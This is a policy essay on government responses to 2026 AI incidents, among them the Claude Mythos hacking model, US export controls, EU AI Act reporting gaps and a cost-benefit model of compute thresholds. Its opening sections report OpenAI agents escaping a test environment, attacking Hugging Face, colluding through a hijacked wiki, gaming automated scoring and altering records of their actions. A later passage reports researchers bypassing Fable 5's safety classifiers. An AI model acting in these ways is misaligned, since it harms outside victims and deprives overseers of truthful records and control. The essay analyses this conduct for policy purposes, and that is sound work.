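Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The agents made about 18,000 posts over two months before outside researchers found them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Reuters established that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before saying anything.

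At OpenAI's invitation, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had communicated with one another without authorisation, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents had already found a way to produce answers to the hacking test. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could pass the answers off as honestly earned. They also altered records of their actions.

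These findings are more useful than a crash count because they describe why the agents misbehaved. One of the investigators, writing on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. That fear is reasonable, because a more capable group of agents with the same motive might hide its activity better, and a record with no incidents would then be as consistent with concealment as with safety.

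OpenAI had some control over what the investigators could learn. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at the company and examined events from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, before that period. The San Francisco news site Mission Local adds that the researchers agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The researchers said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

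METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Researchers would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for what had encouraged the behaviour. Aviation has long had independent accident investigators, and Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that they examine test flights as well as commercial ones. AI has no equivalent body, so the public learned about the agents' motives only because OpenAI gave outsiders access.

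### What counts as a serious incident

How much developers have to report to the Commission's AI Office depends on what the EU AI Act calls a serious incident. Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
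- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025, but another law firm, Freshfields, says it covers only high-risk systems, not the separate duty on developers of general-purpose models.

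The voluntary code of practice for those developers is more specific. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The Next Web gives the other deadlines as five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause, and companies must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

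All four outcomes in the Act are harms. An agent that escapes from a test environment harms nobody if engineers catch it before it reaches anyone else's computers, and neither does an agent that fabricates results if a colleague checks them in time. The takeover of the German wiki is close to these cases, because nobody has shown measurable damage. The Next Web observes that such misbehaviour has no obvious reporting deadline. OpenAI did file a report about the wiki, but neither the company nor the Commission has said which obligation it was meeting.

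California's law leaves out even more. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law expressly excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running, so OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face, although it had a real victim. At a hearing on August 10, a state official confirmed that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The entry in the OECD's monitor, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), does treat the event as an incident, because the models' malfunction directly led to a cyberattack. A legislator who counted only incidents reported under California's law would have missed one of the best-known AI incidents of the year.

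A narrow definition has advantages. Agents often misbehave in tests, which are meant to reveal such failures safely. If companies had to report every failure within days, officials would receive far more reports than they could read, and companies might run less demanding tests to have fewer failures to report. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services said the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

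Aviation suggests a way around this. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and they now send in about 100,000 reports a year. The reports help safety officials find dangerous patterns before they cause a crash. But pilots are willing to report partly because a report seldom leads to a penalty. If AI regulators used near misses to trigger restrictions as well as to learn about danger, companies would be less willing to report them. Requiring reports by law, with fines for leaving things out, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

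### What officials did next

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible, since the bill would have required yearly outside audits. But Wiener was defending his own bill while running for Congress, and nobody can know whether an auditor would have noticed what OpenAI's staff missed. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, now wants SB 53 strengthened.

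The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against model developers took effect less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The Commission first used them in August, when it demanded information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. By October, officials were asking, among other things, whether developers ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

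On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues that the attack on Hugging Face therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. The tests were internal, the model mainly responsible had never been released, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market. Küsters calls the gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. They may therefore learn the most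 about a model's dangers before most of the Act's requirements apply.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The exemption also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and nobody planned for these agents to reach the real world. The Commission's argument is reasonable, though a court might well reject it for a model the company never offered to anyone.

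None of these official steps had restricted either company's models by early December, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI itself decided to pause training for two weeks. California, by contrast, took Waymo's cars off the freeway although they had not touched another vehicle. The agents had done more harm than the cars, but OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to test a model that could hack, whereas Waymo needed a permit to drive on a freeway.

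### A law that followed a disaster

Incidents can lead to much tighter rules, as a poisonous medicine sold in the United States in 1937 did. That September, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked well against bacterial infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison, and many of the victims were children. The company had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but it did not test for toxicity because no law required it to.

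Officials from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) travelled around the country and recovered most of what the company had sold. They could legally seize it only because the label said "elixir", which implied that the medicine contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no grounds to act. The Commission's lawyers are in a similar position today, because they have to search a statute for a duty that covers what happened, though its drafters did not have such an event in mind.

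The deaths led to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required evidence that a new drug was safe before it could be sold. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the act on June 25, 1938, about eight months after the deaths became known.

Legislators could move that quickly because the deaths overcame resistance to a bill they were already debating. The victims were identifiable, and it was clear which product had killed them. The European ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people followed a similar pattern, since there were many identifiable victims and a new AI law was already under negotiation. The agents' victims in 2026 were companies and the owner of an abandoned website, and harm to them is a much weaker basis for a political campaign.

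We can also learn little from one success about how often disasters lead to good laws, because people remember the disasters that did. It may be too early to judge the response to the agents. Even if Congress moved as fast as it did in 1938, it would not pass a law until about March 2027.

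## How governments responded to Claude Mythos in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at hacking that the company decided not to offer it to the public. Governments faced a dangerous ability that had not yet hurt anybody, whereas OpenAI's agents gave officials an incident to investigate three months later. The Mythos case is the closest there has been to a real test of how governments handle a capability jump.

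### How big the jump was

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic claimed that the model was a large improvement in both skills. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, although automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times.

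Outside tests matter because a company has reasons to talk up its own model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the Institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

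The most careful attempt to measure the jump is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review by the research group Epoch AI. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into one index. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI explains that sceptics who considered the two models equally good were often looking at scores for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

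The evidence about finding flaws is much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they were also searching much harder. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos may mainly have been better at telling real and serious flaws from the rest, which still saves defenders and attackers a lot of work.

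Epoch AI's trend line would have predicted exploits this good in about November 2026, with an uncertainty range of July 2026 to May 2027. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points to earlier signs, including sophisticated hacking by models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend once you allow for its greater size and the time that had passed, although developers' renewed ability to build larger models was itself a break.

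People who measure AI could already see progress heading toward a model like Mythos, though it arrived early. It was still sudden for legislators. The EU took two years to go from a finished AI Act to enforceable rules for general-purpose models, and a government that started from nothing in April would not have been ready even by November.

### Sixty-six days to a binding restriction

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. These organisations were meant to find and fix software flaws before attackers had a similar model. The table shows what followed in the United States.

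| Date (2026) | Days since the announcement | Event | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 0 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview to selected organisations | No |
| May 21 | 44 | President Trump calls off the signing of a draft order | No |
| June 2 | 56 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Not on developers |
| June 9 | 63 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners | No |
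| June 12 | 66 | The Commerce Department puts export controls on both models | Yes |
| June 26 | 80 | Commerce exempts some users of Mythos 5; OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 | The controls only |
| June 30 | 84 | Commerce lifts the controls | |
| July 8 | 92 | The administration clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | No |
| Early August | About 120 | Officials finish the voluntary framework and do not publish it | No |
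| September 29 | 175 | Six companies sign an accord at the White House | No |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell responded to the Claude Mythos announcement in April by calling an urgent meeting with financial executives, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested a licensing system like the one for medicines, but the technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted. By the time Trump signed the June executive order, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release.

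Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21 but withdrew it over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signed order cut the government's time with a model before release from 90 days to 30. The Next Web describes the 90-day review as mandatory, but CSIS, which compared the order with a leaked draft, says that the earlier version was voluntary too. If CSIS is right, the president gave up less than the headlines suggested, because companies could have declined the review under either version.

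CSIS judged that concern about Mythos had barely changed the administration's approach. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department restricted two commercial models.

The government therefore responded 66 days after the announcement, or three days after the public release of Fable 5. Both are fair measures of the lag, since Anthropic did not let the general public use the model for the first 63 days, and the government had less reason to hurry during that time. Even 66 days slightly understates the lag, because Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for some weeks before it told anyone outside the company.

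The restriction also seems not to have covered Mythos Preview, the model that caused the alarm. Anthropic said the directive affected only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found Mythos 5 only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview.

### Why Commerce restricted the models

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had classifiers that blocked most requests about hacking, along with quite a few harmless requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to trusted defenders.

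The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the letter did not specify the danger. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

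According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a report by researchers at Amazon had alarmed officials. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, even Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

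Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's account is more specific because it names the models that could do the same thing, but Anthropic ran those tests itself and badly wanted its product back. The chief executive of a cybersecurity company who had seen the research gave Anthropic's account some support, telling Fortune (2026) that the research was not geared toward offensive purposes.

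The reason a senior official gave Fox Business was mostly Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, and a source familiar with the calls said the company had dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes without giving details, that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that it never refused to fix anything. If the official's account is right, the government acted because of how the developer behaved, which is closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for supervising companies than to any test of what the model could do.

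The government acted preemptively, on evidence that a safeguard had failed in a test. Neither side cited any actual harm. Anthropic said it had not heard of any jailbreak that led to a harmful result, and officials' reported explanations concerned how the wrong people might use the model.

The Commerce Department based its directive on rules written for other purposes. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied partly on a 2018 statute about exporting emerging technologies, and also on a rule meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm calls several parts of this approach new. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it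 had said that using software over the internet is not an export. A bill to extend its powers to remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that some legislators thought it still lacked them. An American customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

Commerce had to use the law it had, like the officials who seized the 1937 elixir because of its label. It treated the model's foreign users as export customers and barred them, including Canadians. This remedy fitted the danger badly. The concern was a flaw in Fable's safeguards that an American criminal could have exploited as easily as a foreign one, and the letter did not order Anthropic to fix that flaw.

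### How access came back

On June 26, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later, it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic made several promises in exchange. It would search for security risks and deal with them, tell the government about malicious activity, and help to write standards for later models. Users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

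Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts ordinary programmers more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the old safeguards were bad enough to justify taking the product away from everyone.

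The episode also exposed a gap in the idea of a capability threshold. Everyone agreed that the underlying model was dangerous, but they disagreed about how much its safeguards could be allowed to leak, and no law or company framework set a limit. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed a scale that would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score near the bottom on the first criterion, if Anthropic's tests are right. The companies writing the scale would also apply it, so a regulator would want to check the scores, but an agreed measure of this sort would have given both sides a better basis for their argument on June 12.

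### OpenAI takes the hint

On the day Commerce partly relaxed the controls, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company had planned an open launch but limited it at the administration's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this bad news. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

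No law required OpenAI to wait. These details come from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, which argues that a law was hardly needed because OpenAI had just watched a rival lose its newest product overnight. The think tank concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but says the steps together amount to one. The June order, however, expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

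The term fits GPT-5.6 fairly well, since a company with a finished product waited for permission to sell it. Calling it a system is more of a stretch, because a licence applicant normally knows what to submit, what standard applies and how to appeal. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework for frontier models in early August, but it had still not published it by October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had seen it. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces represent one critic.

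By September, the agent incidents had shifted the debate. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of the three state laws on frontier AI called the incidents a "warning shot". On September 29, Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies and signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law "over time".

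Trump signed an executive order the same day, unrelated to safety, that tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). It also gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition.

Nearly six months after the announcement, the only binding federal restriction had lasted 18 days, and only a secret framework and a set of promises remained.

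### What the rules on the books did

Compute thresholds had almost no effect on how governments responded. The US federal threshold ended when Biden's executive order was revoked in January 2025. California had the only state threshold law in force, and even if Mythos exceeded its threshold, the law could have required a report about the model but could not have restricted it.

Supporters of compute thresholds can fairly reply that their approach was never tried. If Mythos owed much of its ability to its size, as thezvi thinks, it was the kind of model a compute threshold should catch. If Biden's order had survived and the training run had exceeded its threshold, Anthropic would have had to tell the government about the run in advance and share its test results. Officials might have had months to prepare. It is hard to say how much they would have gained, because Anthropic had been working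 with government testers for nearly two years and was already discussing Mythos with officials when it announced the model.

Mythos was almost certainly above the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, so Anthropic already owed the Act's systemic-risk duties. But the European Commission's enforcement powers began only on August 2, 117 days after the announcement of Mythos and 54 days after the release of Fable. Until then, the Commission could ask Anthropic to cooperate but could not compel it. The US had no statute on frontier models, but Europeans lost access to Fable in June because an American official had signed a letter about US national security.

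Anthropic restricted Mythos because of the hacking abilities it had seen in testing, although its Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for hacking. In its announcement, the company justified the restriction by the damage that such abilities could do to economies, public safety and national security, and did not invoke the policy. Anthropic seems to have used its judgement rather than followed a rule. The judgement was good, but Anthropic could also revise it, and nine weeks later the company decided that its safeguards were ready for a public release.

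The capability threshold in Executive Order 14409 came too late for Fable, which was released a week after the signing. Agencies had until about August 1 to build the classified benchmark. Fox Business reports that officials had told Anthropic to expect the release to be the order's first test case, even though the procedure for judging it did not exist yet.

A record-based rule would have given regulators nothing to act on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2 the first 50 or so partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations to join. On its record alone, the model looked like one of the most useful security tools ever built. A regulator who counted near misses, as the New York court did with the dog at the window, could perhaps have used the Amazon report, but that report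 existed only because a model of this class was already on sale.

Ball's version of waiting, in which a convincing test is enough to prompt a new law, does better. Anthropic's announcement arguably met that standard on April 7. But by early December, 242 days later, Congress had passed none of the three main proposals before it.

### Improvisation, speed and favouritism

Many observers think the affair proves that the United States needs a statute. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the process used here did not meet that standard. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce often sends private letters of this type to chip exporters, but unless the government considers broader safety rules, it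 may have no other tool when it is worried about an AI model.

Improvising caused clear problems. Customers lost access to a product for more than two weeks over a flaw that weaker models may have shared. Anthropic had to work out the government's objection from a phone call and a letter without details. A court may reject the government's legal theory, and a developer with less to lose might have ignored the letter and sued. A statute could have let officials order the specific repair that Anthropic eventually made. An official with a clear power to suspend models could still have misread the Amazon report, but Anthropic would have had somewhere to appeal.

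The opposite reading is that the government responded well. It halted a dangerous product three days after launch, obtained a fix and new commitments, and let the product return within the month. That bears out Ball's 2024 prediction that Washington would react quickly and forcefully to an obvious danger.

Critics of the administration give this reading too little credit, but it leaves out what made the speed possible. Congress had passed the export law eight years earlier, so officials had a statute to use, though not a suitable one. They were also dealing with an American company that ran the model on computers it or its partners controlled, and that obeyed within hours. Officials moved quickly only after the release, having produced a voluntary order in the nine weeks before it.

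The charge of favouritism is the hardest to assess. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon since February over being designated a supply-chain risk, and Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. GPT-5.5, which Anthropic says could reproduce what Fable had done, stayed on the market. The Center for American Progress describes worse hypothetical cases, such as an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delaying a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in.

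These last examples are hypothetical, and the Center itself allows that another administration might have taken the same action against Anthropic. OpenAI also had to hold back a model, which counts against the idea that Anthropic was the only target. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order. That difference could reflect a grudge, or it could reflect timing, since OpenAI consulted the government before launching and had Anthropic's example to learn from. Outsiders cannot tell which, and this is the strongest part of the complaint. With a published standard, people could check whether officials had treated similar models the same way. As long as the framework stays secret, companies that lose by a decision will suspect bias even when officials were impartial.

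Anthropic, a private company, made choices of this kind too when it decided which businesses would get a head start on fixing their software. Its first partners included some of the richest companies in the world. This was defensible because flaws in their products affect nearly everyone. But nobody elected Anthropic to make that decision, and a small hospital left off the list had no more recourse against Anthropic than Anthropic had against the Commerce Department.

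### One cautious developer

All of this happened because Anthropic chose to announce the ability and hold the model back. If it had put Mythos Preview on general sale on April 7 with weak safeguards, officials might have stopped it within three days, as they did with Fable. But by the time they stopped Fable in June, they had spent two months focused on the issue, so without that preparation they might have needed the full 66 days. The record isn't enough to tell which would have happened.

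We also don't know how much danger the restraint averted. No catastrophe occurred while Mythos was restricted, but none occurred after GPT-5.5 launched either. Epoch AI thinks that wide access to Mythos-level abilities would probably have required everyone to patch software much faster to avoid a wave of successful attacks.

Hacking was also comparatively easy to defend against. Defenders could use the same model to repair their systems, so a delay of a few weeks was useful. A delay that short would help much less against a model that could design a pathogen, because a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a software patch.

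Every official response also depended on access to the developer. Commerce could write to Anthropic, and Anthropic could turn the model off, but a letter to a foreign company that had already published its model's weights would have achieved nothing.

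## Which approach loses more when a dangerous capability arrives suddenly

A rough calculation helps to compare the cost of responding too late with the cost of a threshold that misses the dangerous model. The government can respond after harm in either case, so the question is whether advance duties are worth adding. The answer depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance in any year of a capability jump that leads to serious harm
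- *d*, the share of dangerous models that the trigger catches
- *H*, the harm done before a record-based system responds
- *F*, the yearly cost of advance duties on models that turn out to be harmless

If catching a model prevents the harm, advance duties save p × d × H in an average year. Classification in advance therefore costs less than waiting when:

p × d × H > F

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jump comes once every ten years on average (p = 0.1), that it does $200 billion of harm before officials respond, and that advance duties cost $5 billion a year. Waiting then costs an average of $20 billion a year. The duties are worth their cost if the trigger prevents more than a quarter of that harm (*d* > 0.25), so a threshold that caught only one dangerous model in three would still be worth having.

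Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Change to the example | Share of dangerous models the trigger must catch |
|---|---|
| None | More than 25% |
| Harm before a response doubles to $400 billion | More than 12.5% |
| The duties prevent only half the harm from the models they catch | More than 50% |
| A jump comes once every 50 years | No trigger is good enough |
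| The duties cost $25 billion a year | No trigger is good enough |

Someone who thinks a jump very unlikely, or the duties very expensive, should reject classification in advance, however accurate the trigger is. No one can look up the true values of *p* and *H*. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing frontier AI risk, quotes the complaint that machine learning researchers have no agreed standards for quantifying catastrophic risk, and adds that this is as much a problem for self-regulation as for government regulation. People who prefer to wait also rely on an estimate of *p*, even if they never write it down.

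### Harm that grows while officials respond

The harm *H* depends on the response lag. In the simplest case, it builds up at a steady rate of *h* a day until a binding restriction takes effect after *L* days:

H = h × L

The $200 billion in the example could be $2 billion a day for 100 days. To save more than it costs, the trigger then has to catch a share greater than 5 ÷ (0.1 × 2 × L), or 25 ÷ L, where L is the number of days officials take to respond. That threshold is 38% for the 66 days the US government took to restrict Anthropic's models in 2026, and 10% for the 242 days during which Congress passed no law. If officials always responded within 25 days, even a perfect trigger would cost more than it saved.

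Quick emergency powers can partly replace a good threshold. A government that dislikes thresholds could reduce its risk by giving officials clear power to suspend models, but legislators would have to pass the law granting that power before the emergency.

Delay does more damage when the harm spreads. If total damage starts at $1 billion and doubles every ten days, it reaches about $97 billion after 66 days and $194 billion after 76, so the last ten days add as much damage as all the earlier ones together. The doubling continues until the attackers run out of targets or the victims repair their systems.

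In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. This describes Congress better than the Commerce Department, which acted three days after Fable's release. Amodei had argued for passing transparency laws first and adding stricter rules once those laws had produced evidence, even though he expected powerful AI within one or two years. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* calls this gradual approach "dangerously naive" on such a timeline. The objection is sound if the forecast is right, because legislators might need most of those two years to pass the first law.

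### Irreversible harm and irreversible policy

Some losses are permanent, and the calculation can include them. Let *r* be the chance that the harm from a jump is irreversible, and *C* the cost if it is. The expected harm becomes:

(1 − r) × H + r × C

If the chance of a permanent loss worth $10 trillion is 1%, this comes to $298 billion, and the trigger has to catch only about 17% of dangerous models. If the chance is 5%, it comes to $690 billion, and the trigger has to catch only about 7%.

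This reasoning can justify almost any duty if *C* is large enough, and nobody can check *C*. It also assumes that the trigger catches models that could do irreversible harm as reliably as it catches others. If a test finds most models that can hack but hardly any that could help design a pathogen, its average success rate is misleading.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) separates reversible from irreversible harm in a model of what AI agents might do. A company can review an agent's actions, keep the ability to undo them, or prevent the agent from taking them. In the model, review and the ability to undo actions cannot substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible. This follows almost directly from the definition of irreversible harm, but it matters here because record-based regulation consists mostly of review and repair.

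Policies can be hard to reverse too. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) examines when governments should act against pollution such as greenhouse gases. One reason to wait for better information is that if a government makes power stations install expensive filters and the pollution proves harmless, the money can't be recovered. But the pollution may do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early.

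Pindyck works out how large the first effect can be. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would start the policy once the estimated damage from each unit of pollution reached a certain level. When future damage is uncertain and the policy's costs are unrecoverable, that level rises by a factor of:

γ ÷ (γ − 1)

Here γ is a number above 1 that gets smaller as uncertainty grows. If the damage per unit varies by about 20% a year with no overall trend, and future costs count for 4% less each year, then γ is 2 and the government should wait until the damage is twice as high as the ordinary analysis requires. Sims, an environmental economist, writes that this effect is often larger than the opposite effect of irreversible damage.

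That is a serious argument for waiting, but its strength depends on what the rules require. A company that has registered a model or run some tests has spent little it cannot recover. Rebuilding its data centres to resist foreign spies is more like installing filters at a power station, where much of the cost cannot be recovered. In Pindyck's model, the stock of pollution also shrinks naturally over time, whereas copies of a published AI model do not decay. Newer models may make those copies less useful, however.

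### Is a missed threshold worse than no threshold?

When a threshold misses a dangerous model, general law still applies to its developer. Victims can sue, prosecutors can charge criminals, and officials can use whatever emergency powers they have. The government therefore seems to have lost only *F*, the cost of duties that turned out not to help. Courts deal badly with diffuse or untraceable harms, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out, but they would do no better without the threshold.

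The argument fails if the law that creates the threshold also removes other protections. A June 2026 draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A federal threshold that missed a dangerous model could then have left the public with less protection than before.

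A threshold can also create false confidence. Hospitals and banks may assume that regulators have dealt with dangerous models, and spend less on their own defences. Suppose that this makes each missed model 10% more harmful. Using the original numbers, classification in advance now pays only if:

20 × d − 2 × (1 − d) > 5

The trigger has to catch about 32% of dangerous models instead of 25%. If false confidence adds 25% to the harm, it has to catch 40%. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, but regulators in other fields have trusted their own approvals for too long, as with the Boeing 737 MAX.

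Duties designed for one danger may not help with another. Under the American order of June 2026, for example, a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses would not count as a covered frontier model. Protecting the weights from theft and keeping a current list of whom to call at each company help against many dangers, but classifiers trained to block hacking requests do not.

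A poor trigger can also direct attention to the wrong developers. If a regulator has enough staff to examine 20 models a year and 20 harmless ones cross the threshold, nobody will examine the dangerous model just below it. Without the threshold, the same staff might have followed up a rumour or a worrying benchmark score.

On the other hand, a regulator that has been watching the wrong models still has trained staff, working tests and industry contacts, which could shorten its response when a missed model causes trouble. In the example, reducing the harm from missed models by 10% would fully offset a 10% increase from false confidence. A threshold that misses a dangerous model is probably not much worse than no threshold, provided that other laws remain in force and officials tell the public how much the threshold leaves out.

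### When a late response is too late

One advantage of record-based regulation is that its failures are visible. After a large cyberattack, the public will usually demand a response, and legislators have a specific problem to solve. The harm from unnecessary advance duties is harder to see, because people don't notice the products that companies never built, so an unnecessary duty can last for decades.

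Even a correct response, such as an order to the developer, does little good once copies of a model are beyond the government's reach, and copying takes very little time. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes. Anyone can download it in less than two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second.

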